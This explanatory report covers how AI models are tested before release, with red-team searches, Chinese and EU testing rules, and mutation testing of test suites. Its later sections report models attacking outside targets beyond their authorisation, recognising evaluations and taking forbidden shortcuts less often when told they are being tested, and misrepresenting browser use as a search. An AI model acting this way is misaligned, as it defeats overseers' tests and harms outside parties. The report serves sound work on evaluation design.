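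Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, gave four language models the same instructions and had each attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. Each model fully succeeded in between 25 and 85 runs, and one used 98 different strategies. Because the target was ordinary software, most of the variation came from the attacking models. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the result of a single run depends largely on chance.

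In CART, the cumulative failure rates of GPT-5.5's seven searches changed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the 225th test and the 285th. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but a running average almost always settles as tests accumulate. Even if the failure rate in the last 60 tests had been 10 points higher than in the first 225, the overall rate would have risen by only about 2 points. A second search from the beginning could still settle at a different rate.

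### Comparing two searches

Suppose the airline hires one contractor to search its current assistant and another to search a possible replacement. The first reports a failure rate of 30% and the second 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says that such a figure depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the tests were sampled, as well as on the model.

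Each contractor should therefore report the tester model's exact version and instructions, what the model could see of earlier results, and whether it had been trained on similar targets. The reported budget should include the number of tests, turns per dialogue, retries and restarts. The contractor also has to state whether the failure rate is the share of tests that produced a failure or the share of goals reached at least once.

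The airline needs to know the judge's version, criteria and error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates separately for each target and each method, because a single overall accuracy figure can hide the problem in their example.

The starting cases also need checking. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from an earlier study, they found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A search that starts from such cases can report many failures that nobody needs to fix.

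Finally, each contractor should run the search several times with different random seeds and report every result, including runs that stopped early. Service outages cut short 39 of the 100 runs by one of Erdem's models, and an earlier draft of the paper counted those errors as refusals. If the airline can pay for only a few runs, it should have one contractor search both assistants with the same tester model, judge and budget. Differences between the runs will still be partly due to chance, but they won't come from a change of contractor.

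## What current rules require of tests before release

A rule on testing can specify the exact questions or only the kinds of question, and it can set how many to ask, how to ask them and what score is enough. It can also simply require companies to test. China has a national standard that sets most of these points for chatbots and similar services, though it contains no test questions. The European Union's AI Act contains none either and leaves most of these points to the company. Its rules on testing high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

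### China's question banks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their filing and registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "socialist core values", from incitement to subvert the state to violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The airline's cabin-class mistake would hardly fit any of the 31 risks, so an assistant could make it constantly and still pass.

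The tests draw on three banks of questions.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum per topic | Minimum drawn for a test | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for harmful content | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
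| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. It detects models that do well on the other two banks by refusing anything sensitive.

For the first bank, people judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and software such as keyword filters or classification models judges the answers to at least 1,000. Both results have to reach 90%. People also check the refusals. But whoever builds the bank writes the criteria for recognising each risk, so two services with the same score may have answered different questions and been judged with different strictness.

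Providers must update all three banks at least once a month, though the standard sets no minimum number of new questions. Testers could make the procedure slightly adaptive by using these updates to add questions similar to those that exposed failures the month before, but nothing requires them to.

The standard comes closer to adaptive search in its advice on training. It suggests that providers build a bank of questions that can make their model produce risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test again. However, it doesn't require them to keep these questions separate from the ones that decide whether the model passes, so a provider could train its model on the same questions used to test it.

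Each test in the standard submits single questions, with no follow-up turns, and scores the answers. It would therefore miss an assistant that gives the right baggage limit and then backs down when the customer objects. The standard also doesn't require anyone to test the model by attacking it. To deal with malicious inputs, providers must monitor what users send, and the assessor checks that they have a detection plan and logs.

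The standard also has limited legal force. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal scores are in an appendix labelled "for reference". In a note to the English translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

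### What a score of 90% allows

A sample of 1,000 questions measures performance on the bank precisely, especially if the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, so the sample covers half of it. Suppose the bank is that size, a model always answers a given question the same way, and the judges make no mistakes. If the model answers 88% of the bank acceptably, it has less than a 1% chance of scoring 90% or more on the sample. The chance is about 9% if it answers 89% acceptably, and about 50% if it answers exactly 90% acceptably.

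The score is a much weaker measure of how often users will meet harmful content, because the question bank doesn't have to resemble what users ask. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, and whoever builds the bank can distribute the other 870 freely. Adding easy questions would raise the score without any change to the model.

The 90% mark also applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass while failing every question on some of them. Seven of the 31 risks concern other people's rights, including privacy, defamation and harm to someone's health. At the minimum of 20 questions each, they make up 7% of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed all of these questions and no others would have about 70 failures in a sample of 1,000, and the standard allows 100. The refusal tests wouldn't necessarily catch this either, because they don't have to cover these seven risks.

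### Thresholds that the company sets

The AI Act's detailed testing rules apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and others because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. An assistant that only changes flight bookings would probably not be high-risk, but software that screens an airline's cabin crew applicants would be.

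*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, would require the company to test the software before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the software's purpose. The article doesn't set the metrics, the thresholds or the number of tests. It also doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, and the choice of definition can decide whether the software passes.

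For example, the company could decide in advance that the software may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. In a test on 1,000 qualified applicants, the software would then pass with up to 50 errors. If the company instead required 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%, the software could make no more than 38. Both rules seem to fit the wording.

The article also requires tests to help the company choose measures to reduce risk, which an adaptive search can do well, and to ensure that the system performs consistently, which takes a representative sample.

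The article fixes thresholds but not questions, so an auditor can make up questions during the test. Zhou and colleagues' method appears compatible with it, since the required accuracy and the risk of a false alarm are set beforehand. But a limit on the failure rate alone would be a poor threshold for an ordinary adaptive search, because that rate depends heavily on the tester model and judge, as the CART experiments showed. The company would have to fix those in advance too.

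These rules are not yet binding. They were due to apply in August 2026 for high-risk uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late.

The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

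### A ban that turns on reproducibility

The same amendment added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending the system for this use. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban applies if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

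The ban doesn't prescribe a test, but the word "reproducible" affects what testers need to show. One prohibited image from a long search may not be enough to establish a violation. Testers could save the prompt that produced the image and rerun it many times to measure its elicitation probability. The preamble doesn't say how high that probability has to be. An image that appears in half of all attempts is clearly reproducible, but it's debatable whether one that appears once in 10,000 attempts is.

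The preamble also expects the safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a stored list of plain requests wouldn't be enough to test them. It allows for red-teaming that checks compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material, where national law provides a defence for such testing.

### Adversarial testing of the most advanced models

The airline's assistant may run on a model that falls under stricter rules than the assistant itself. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing.

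This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's powers include obtaining access to models for evaluation and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also adopted a regulation on how it will carry out its own evaluations and select independent experts for them.

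Article 55 requires elements of both methods, but the adversarial tests don't have to be adaptive. Its wording would allow a developer to replay a file of known attacks if this still counted as the state of the art. The article also doesn't set a required number of tests or a pass mark.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though under the Code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence. The Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing rules. Meta and DeepSeek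 aren't on the list and would have to demonstrate compliance in another way for any model that Article 55 covers.

Signatories to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They can choose among many kinds of evaluation, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but they must include open-ended testing that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A developer that only replayed stored prompts would therefore not meet this requirement. The requirement doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough, or whether each result has to influence the next test.

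Evaluations must also be reproducible, which is harder to achieve with an adaptive search than with a stored test. A developer could probably meet both requirements by recording the search's settings, saving every failure the search finds, and replaying those failures.

The Code is most demanding on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Signatories must minimise the risk that a test understates the model's abilities, including because the model deliberately underperforms. They can give the model more computing time or better tools, fine-tune it, or improve their prompts. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do and how customers are likely to use the model.

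The Code ties the test budget to what an attacker could do, but it doesn't set a number. If an attacker can send the same request a thousand times, a success rate from one attempt per request isn't enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight AI companies reported doing. Its examples include cybersecurity tests with flexible limits on the text a model could produce, and tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that allowed five attempts.

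The Code doesn't explicitly require multi-turn tests. Its definition of harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must assess, mentions "multi-turn interactions", but its appendix on evaluations doesn't. The rule about matching expected use still seems to call for dialogue tests if a model will mostly hold conversations.

There is no common pass mark either. Each signatory defines its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin that allows for tests that understate the model's abilities. Two developers could therefore get the same test result and reach different decisions about release.

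The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

To use that second exception, the developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which measure dangerous abilities. Fixed tests work well for this comparison, but a developer that uses the exception can skip the outside evaluators who might have found something the benchmarks missed.

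Signatories report their results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. With each relevant evaluation, they must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. If the judge misgraded one transcript in ten, five samples would have a 41% chance of including a misgraded one, and the office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance.

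CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. The chapter should also become more demanding, because most of its testing requirements refer to the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A search method that met the Code in 2025 may therefore not meet it in 2027.

The table compares what each set of rules fixes, as of December 2026.

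| | GB/T 45654-2025 | AI Act, Article 9 | AI Act, Article 55 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Recommended standard, in effect since November 2025 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Questions | Not fixed; monthly updates | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Question types | 31 risks, with a minimum number of questions for each | Known and foreseeable risks, which the company identifies | Systemic risks | Four named risks and any others the company identifies |
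| Sample size | At least 1,000 for harmful content and 300 for each refusal test | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Pass mark | 90% acceptable answers; refusal rates of at least 95% and at most 5% | Company sets it before testing | None | Company sets its own risk tiers |
| Method | Random draws from stored questions | Not fixed | Standardised protocols and adversarial testing | Must include open-ended testing and state-of-the-art elicitation |
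| Several turns | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not explicitly required |

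## Whether a test written in advance keeps its sensitivity

None of these rules sets a minimum for how many faulty systems a test has to catch. An airline's assistant may pass 95% of a stored test because it follows the policy, or because the test contains nothing that would bring out its faults. Testers can find out which by deliberately adding faults to copies of the assistant and running the test on them.

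### Measuring sensitivity with seeded faults

In mutation testing, software engineers copy a program many times, change one thing in each copy and count how many copies fail the tests. In an airline's program, one copy might allow mixed cabin classes and another might skip the identity check. The tests' sensitivity is the share of faulty copies they flag.

A test that flagged every assistant would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, so the airline also needs sound copies, with only harmless changes such as a reworded greeting. Suppose it makes 20 faulty copies and 20 sound ones.

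| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty copies | 16 | 4 |
| 20 sound copies | 2 | 18 |

The sensitivity is 80% (95% confidence interval 56% to 94%) and the false-alarm rate is 10% (95% confidence interval 1% to 32%). Both figures are rough because there are so few copies.

The meaning of a result also depends on how common faults are. If one in ten new versions has a fault, out of 100 versions the test should flag 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than half of the flagged versions are faulty. A pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2.4%.

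The airline also has to decide when a suite, a set of tests run together, counts as having flagged an assistant. If one failed test is enough, and each of 300 tests wrongly fails a sound assistant 1% of the time, the suite will flag a sound assistant about 95% of the time. Running every test three times and taking the majority result cuts that to about 9%, if the errors are independent. But it also makes the suite more likely to miss faults that appear only occasionally. A test that exposes a fault in 20% of single runs would flag it only 10% of the time.

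Seeded faults stand in for real ones. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, cites evidence from conventional programs that tests which catch seeded faults also tend to catch real ones. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) adds that the seeded faults must resemble real bugs for this to hold.

How well a test suite finds faults in AI agents depends heavily on what it checks. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) seeded 1,084 faults into ten systems in which several agents share the work, for example by removing a restriction on who may use a tool. An agent may still finish its task when it uses a tool it isn't allowed to use, and suites that mainly checked whether the agents finished their tasks caught only about half of the permission violations.

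### Frozen suites on faulty airline and retail assistants

Lin and colleagues used seeded faults to evaluate test suites that their adaptive search had helped to produce. They made eight faulty copies of the airline assistant and eight of a retail assistant, rewriting one passage of each copy's policy to require different behaviour. They chose the faults before running any tests on the copies. The suites were fixed by then, so the tests did not adapt to the faulty assistants.

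A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its tests passed on the original assistant and failed on the faulty copy, and a language model with access to the policy confirmed that the seeded fault caused the failure.

The researchers compared their method, AdaT², with two others that started from the same exploratory conversations. AgentEval, an earlier method they rebuilt, turns the conversations into a map of the assistant's activities and writes one test for each step. In the direct method, a model reads the conversations and writes tests without further guidance. In the table, a test is valid if the policy or the assistant's other documents support every behaviour the test expects.

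| | AdaT² | AgentEval | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: tests in the suite | 300 | 90 | 126 |
| Airline: valid tests | 83.3% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| Airline: false alarms on the original assistant | 0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Airline: faults detected | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Retail: tests in the suite | 276 | 83 | 83 |
| Retail: valid tests | 77.2% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Retail: false alarms on the original assistant | 0% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
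| Retail: faults detected | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Eight out of eight is a small sample. Even if the faults were drawn at random from all faults of this kind, the result would be consistent with a sensitivity as low as 69%. Across both domains, AdaT² caught five faults that AgentEval missed and missed none that AgentEval caught. If the suites were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

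AdaT² also had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval. AgentEval missed three airline faults mainly because it had only 0, 3 and 1 tests of the relevant rules, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. A random sample of 90 AdaT² tests would include about 2, 4 and 4 tests of those rules, so suite size explains a good part of the difference.

It's also unclear how much the adaptive part contributed. The search chose only about half of the tests in the suite, and Lin and colleagues don't report which half caught the faults. In a separate comparison, a version that never updated its preferences covered about as many of the policy's rules as the full version, though fewer of its tests were valid in the airline domain.

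The search also favoured instructions whose tests the assistant passed, because a failed test is often badly written. This suits a frozen suite, since a sound assistant must pass a test before that test can reveal a fault in a later version. It would be a strange choice for finding failures in the current version.

All three retail suites missed the same four faults, which concerned identifying a customer by user ID, handing over to a human, the accepted reasons for cancelling, and exchanges for a different option of the same product. Many tests also check only one side of a rule. For example, an assistant that refused every cabin change would pass the test that requires it to refuse a mixed cabin. In each of the four domains that Lin and colleagues studied, fewer than a quarter of the rules the suites covered had tests on both sides.

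A regulator should expect more false alarms than these results show. The results come only from tests that the language model had already judged valid, using documents that an outside tester may not have. On the faulty copies, the researchers ran only tests of the rule they had changed. A regulator running the whole suite would also get failures from the invalid tests.

Inconclusive results are another drawback, because somebody would have to read them. In the airline domain, 25 of the 89 runs of AdaT²'s tests on faulty copies were inconclusive, compared with 5 of the 60 runs of AgentEval's tests.

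The original assistants also had faults. An expert read all 33 runs across the four domains in which an original assistant failed a valid test. The expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of the 15 runs from AdaT² and 6 of the 18 from AgentEval, but knew which suite each run came from.

### Mentioning a rule and exposing a violation

Regulators often check a test by marking which requirements on a list it covers. Luong and Sanyal (2026), in *REGATTA*, measured how far such a check can be trusted. They wrote 125 requirements for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology in the United States and Vietnam, and listed 25 faults that an AI agent might have. Three language models then wrote 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each.

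The average requirement appeared in 34% of the suites written for its industry and country. Of the 125 requirements, 22 appeared in no suite, including rules on telling borrowers the annual cost of a loan and on banks' capital ratios. In American financial technology, 12 of the 25 requirements never appeared. More suites from the same models would probably have left most of these gaps open.

For each fault, a judge first read the scenarios and decided whether any of them should expose it. Luong and Sanyal then ran the scenarios on an agent with the fault, and the judge decided whether any of them had exposed it. The table gives ranges across the three models that wrote the suites.

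| Kind of fault | Should expose it, from reading | Did expose it, when run |
|---|---|---|
| Required step missing | 78–87% | 95–98% |
| Wrong threshold | 32–75% | 57–72% |
| Wrong calculation | 18–22% | 38–43% |
| Acting outside its role | 17–45% | 18–35% |
| Open to manipulation | 30–70% | 17–28% |

One of the faults shows how a scenario can mention a rule without testing it. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the faulty agent used a threshold of $15,000. A scenario with a $50,000 cash deposit involves the right rule, but both a sound agent and the faulty one would report it. Only a deposit between the two thresholds would reveal the fault. A financial expert reviewed 50 of the judge's readings and disagreed with seven. In all seven, the judge had given credit and the expert hadn't, typically because the scenario involved the right rule but couldn't reveal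 the fault.

The two stages disagreed on about a third of the combinations of fault and suite. When Luong and Sanyal repeated part of the experiment with a newer model on American insurance, the stages agreed 53.6% of the time, slightly less than the 54.9% expected by chance. Two runs of the same scenarios agreed 91.7% of the time, so randomness in the agent's answers can't explain the mismatch. A regulator who wants to know whether a test works therefore has to run it on faulty systems rather than just read it.

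The experiment included no sound agent for comparison, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and some detections may be ordinary mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The agent also had all five of its industry's faults at once. Of the 125 requirements, 24 misstated the law in force, so in a real test a company could fail for obeying the law.

### Fixing only the listed cases

A suite's measured sensitivity applies only to developers who haven't seen it. Suppose the assistant mishandles 20% of cabin changes and the suite contains 40 of them, so about eight fail. If the developer fixes only the assistant's handling of those eight wordings, all 40 tests will pass. The formula for a clean run would then put the failure rate below about 7%, but the assistant would still mishandle nearly 20% of customers' cabin changes. Testing it on 40 new cabin requests would almost certainly reveal the fault.

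SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a repair that leaves this question open. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening. SecureBio, an outside tester, reported this, and a later version refused every request on the same task. OpenAI may have repaired the safeguard in general or only for requests like these, and a second run of a known test can't distinguish the two. (Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

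Two results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, suggest that fixes carry over only partly. OpenAI built a test modelled on an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which earlier models had gone beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI reports that the previous model went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a new test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on. Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by submitting malicious code to a simulated open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. Anyone relying on the first test alone would have expected close to zero. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2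 of 500 runs. The new test differs from the first in other ways too, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how narrow OpenAI's repair was.

Developers can check whether a repair is narrow by testing the model on attacks from a source they did not use in training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that had not produced any training data. If Astra resisted these prompts much less well than prompts from the attacking model used in training, part of its improvement would be specific to the attacks it had trained on.

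A regulator could measure the same weakness with seeded faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) proposes having a language model write faulty programs with and without seeing the tests, then running the programs that pass on a larger set of tests to check which are really faulty. In the airline example, one model would write faulty assistants after reading the frozen suite, and another would write them without reading it. If the suite caught 30% of the first model's faulty assistants and 80% of the second's, the regulator would know roughly how much publishing the suite reduces its sensitivity.

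### Test items in training data

A published test can also end up in a model's training data by accident, because developers train on text from the web. GPT-6 Astra's security tests used known software flaws that the model might have come across before, so OpenAI built a further test from flaws that were at most three months old.

A model that has seen the answers looks more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous abilities, but safer than it is in a test of whether it follows a policy. The first error is at least on the side of caution.

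To estimate the effect, the airline could write new questions on the same topics and test two models on both sets, one trained before the old questions were published and one trained after. Suppose the older model fails 9% of each set, so the sets are about equally hard, while the newer model fails 2% of the old questions and 7% of the new ones. The newer model is somewhat better, but most of its apparent improvement comes from having been trained on the old questions.

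### Models that recognise a test

Secrecy protects a test from both of these problems, but not from a model that works out it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. This awareness has become more common since. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the system card for the next model in the line reports still more signs of this awareness.

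Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and one small experiment suggests that it now can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line telling Anthropic's models that their environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if a test allowed shortcuts in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass only if it recognised the test.

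A model can also behave worse when it believes its environment is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute noted that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, sometimes correctly, and that it may have attacked outside targets only because it thought they weren't real. In earlier incidents, however, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

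The usual seeded faults won't reveal this loss of sensitivity. If the assistant's instructions include a policy of allowing mixed cabins, it will allow them whether or not it suspects a test. The measured sensitivity therefore stays at 80% even as the suite becomes unable to detect misbehaviour that the model shows only when it thinks nobody is checking. Testers would have to seed a fault that disappears when the assistant believes it is being tested to measure that loss.

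### Fresh questions from real conversations

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to build it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the last answer from recent conversations and has the new model write a new one. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

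In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues change the test questions with every release but keep the scoring rules fixed. They used one set of grading instructions to forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then applied the same instructions to real traffic. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

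One study compared a replay method with a stored set of prompts on which earlier models had failed. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the stored prompts in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, though, the replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated one misbehaviour, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual figure was 35.2.

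OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, and says that adversarial testing is still necessary. Newer models may also be more likely to recognize replay as a test. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the previous model and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

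Outsiders have less data because the conversations are private. When OpenAI used the public WildChat collection instead of its own recent data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The airline's regulator could require a random sample of last month's customer conversations, with personal details removed, but a company launching its first assistant wouldn't have any conversations to sample.

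### Five designs a regulator could publish

The table compares five ways to set up a test before release. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, since nobody seems to have run all five on the same faulty systems.

| Design | Sensitivity | Equal treatment | Repeatability | Cost | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public item bank | Measurable, but falls once firms know the items | Same questions for everyone | High | Low | Low |
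| Secret or rotating bank | Lasts longer, but varies between batches | Good within a batch | Good for the regulator, poor for outsiders | Moderate | Fairly high until items leak |
| Fixed search program and budget | Can reach unlisted faults | Same procedure, different questions | Moderate, with several runs | High | Moderate, since firms can rehearse |
| Fixed evidence rules, free choice of tests | Depends on the auditor | Same limit on false alarms, unequal scrutiny | High for the calculation, low for the choice of tests | Few tests, but skilled people | High |
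| Frozen suite plus fresh search | Highest if both parts work | Good for the suite, weaker for the search | High for the suite | Highest | Fairly high |

A public item bank works best when passing the test amounts to obeying the rule. If an assistant must state the baggage limit correctly for each of 40 fares, the regulator can publish all 40 questions, and a developer who trains the assistant to answer them correctly has complied. A public bank works worst when the questions are only a small sample of the cases the rule covers, as they are for most of the failures described so far.

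A secret question bank becomes less secret with use. If the company runs the model on its own computers, its logs will contain every question asked. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions and each assessment draws 1,000 at random. The company will have seen about 75% of the bank after two assessments and about 88% after three. Drawing only 100 at a time would reduce the share seen after three assessments to 14%, but the standard error on a failure rate of 10% would rise from less than one percentage point to about three. Large companies that submit many models also see more of the bank than small ones do.

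Rotating test batches limits the loss of sensitivity, but a new batch may be harder than the last. The regulator can correct for that by keeping a set of reference assistants, some sound and some with deliberately planted faults, and running every batch on all of them. It would also see when a batch misses faults that earlier batches caught.

A fixed search program gives every company the same tester model, judge, budget and number of runs. This removes the largest source of variation in the CART experiments, the choice of tester model. If the program is published, companies can run it themselves beforehand and fix what it finds. This is less of a problem than with a list of questions, because the program can search for other weaknesses once one is fixed, but a developer could still train its model against the kinds of test the program tends to produce. The regulator would have to replace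 the tester model from time to time, and results from before and after each change wouldn't be comparable.

**Fixed evidence rules**, such as the running bet described earlier, are the hardest for a company to rehearse for, because it doesn't know what the auditor will try. Anyone with the record of an audit can also recalculate the verdict. A pass from a weak auditor means little, so the regulator could test auditors before licensing them. Each auditor would examine the reference assistants without knowing which are faulty, and the regulator would publish how many of the faulty ones each auditor caught.

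**A frozen suite with a fresh search** covers both old and new faults, the suite testing for the old ones and the search looking for new ones. If the suite catches 60% of faults and the search catches half of the rest, together they catch 80%. False alarms also add up. If each part wrongly rejects 5% of sound systems and either can block a release, nearly 10% of sound systems will fail, so each part needs a limit of about 2.5% to keep the total at 5%. Failures found by the search can be added to the suite for the next version, preferably with several new wordings of each, so that a repair that fixes only the original wording doesn't pass.

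### What companies need to know in advance

Companies have good reasons to want a predictable test, since they plan releases months ahead and need to know what they have to build. If a test wrongly rejects 10% of sound systems, a company with four releases a year has a 34% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. If the result also depends on which auditor runs the test, two equally safe companies can get different verdicts, and the one that fails may have nothing to fix.

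Secret questions make it harder to catch the regulator's mistakes. About a fifth of the requirements in *REGATTA* misstated the law, and the expert who read AgentEval's 18 failed runs found no fault in 12 of them. A company that sees only its score can't object to errors like these, but it can if it receives the transcript of every failure, has time to respond before the decision, and can ask for a second judge.

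A company can do most of its planning without seeing the test questions. The regulator can publish the requirements, the scoring guide, the pass mark, the test budget, the measured false-alarm rate and some retired questions, and keep the live ones secret. This works less well when auditors choose their own tests, because the same written standard becomes stricter as auditors improve.

New kinds of failure are the hardest case, since no company could have prepared for them. The regulator could block a release over such a failure only if the harm is serious or irreversible, and otherwise give the company a fixed period to repair it. For example, the company could have three months to correct a wrong answer about baggage, but it could not release an assistant that cancels bookings without asking.
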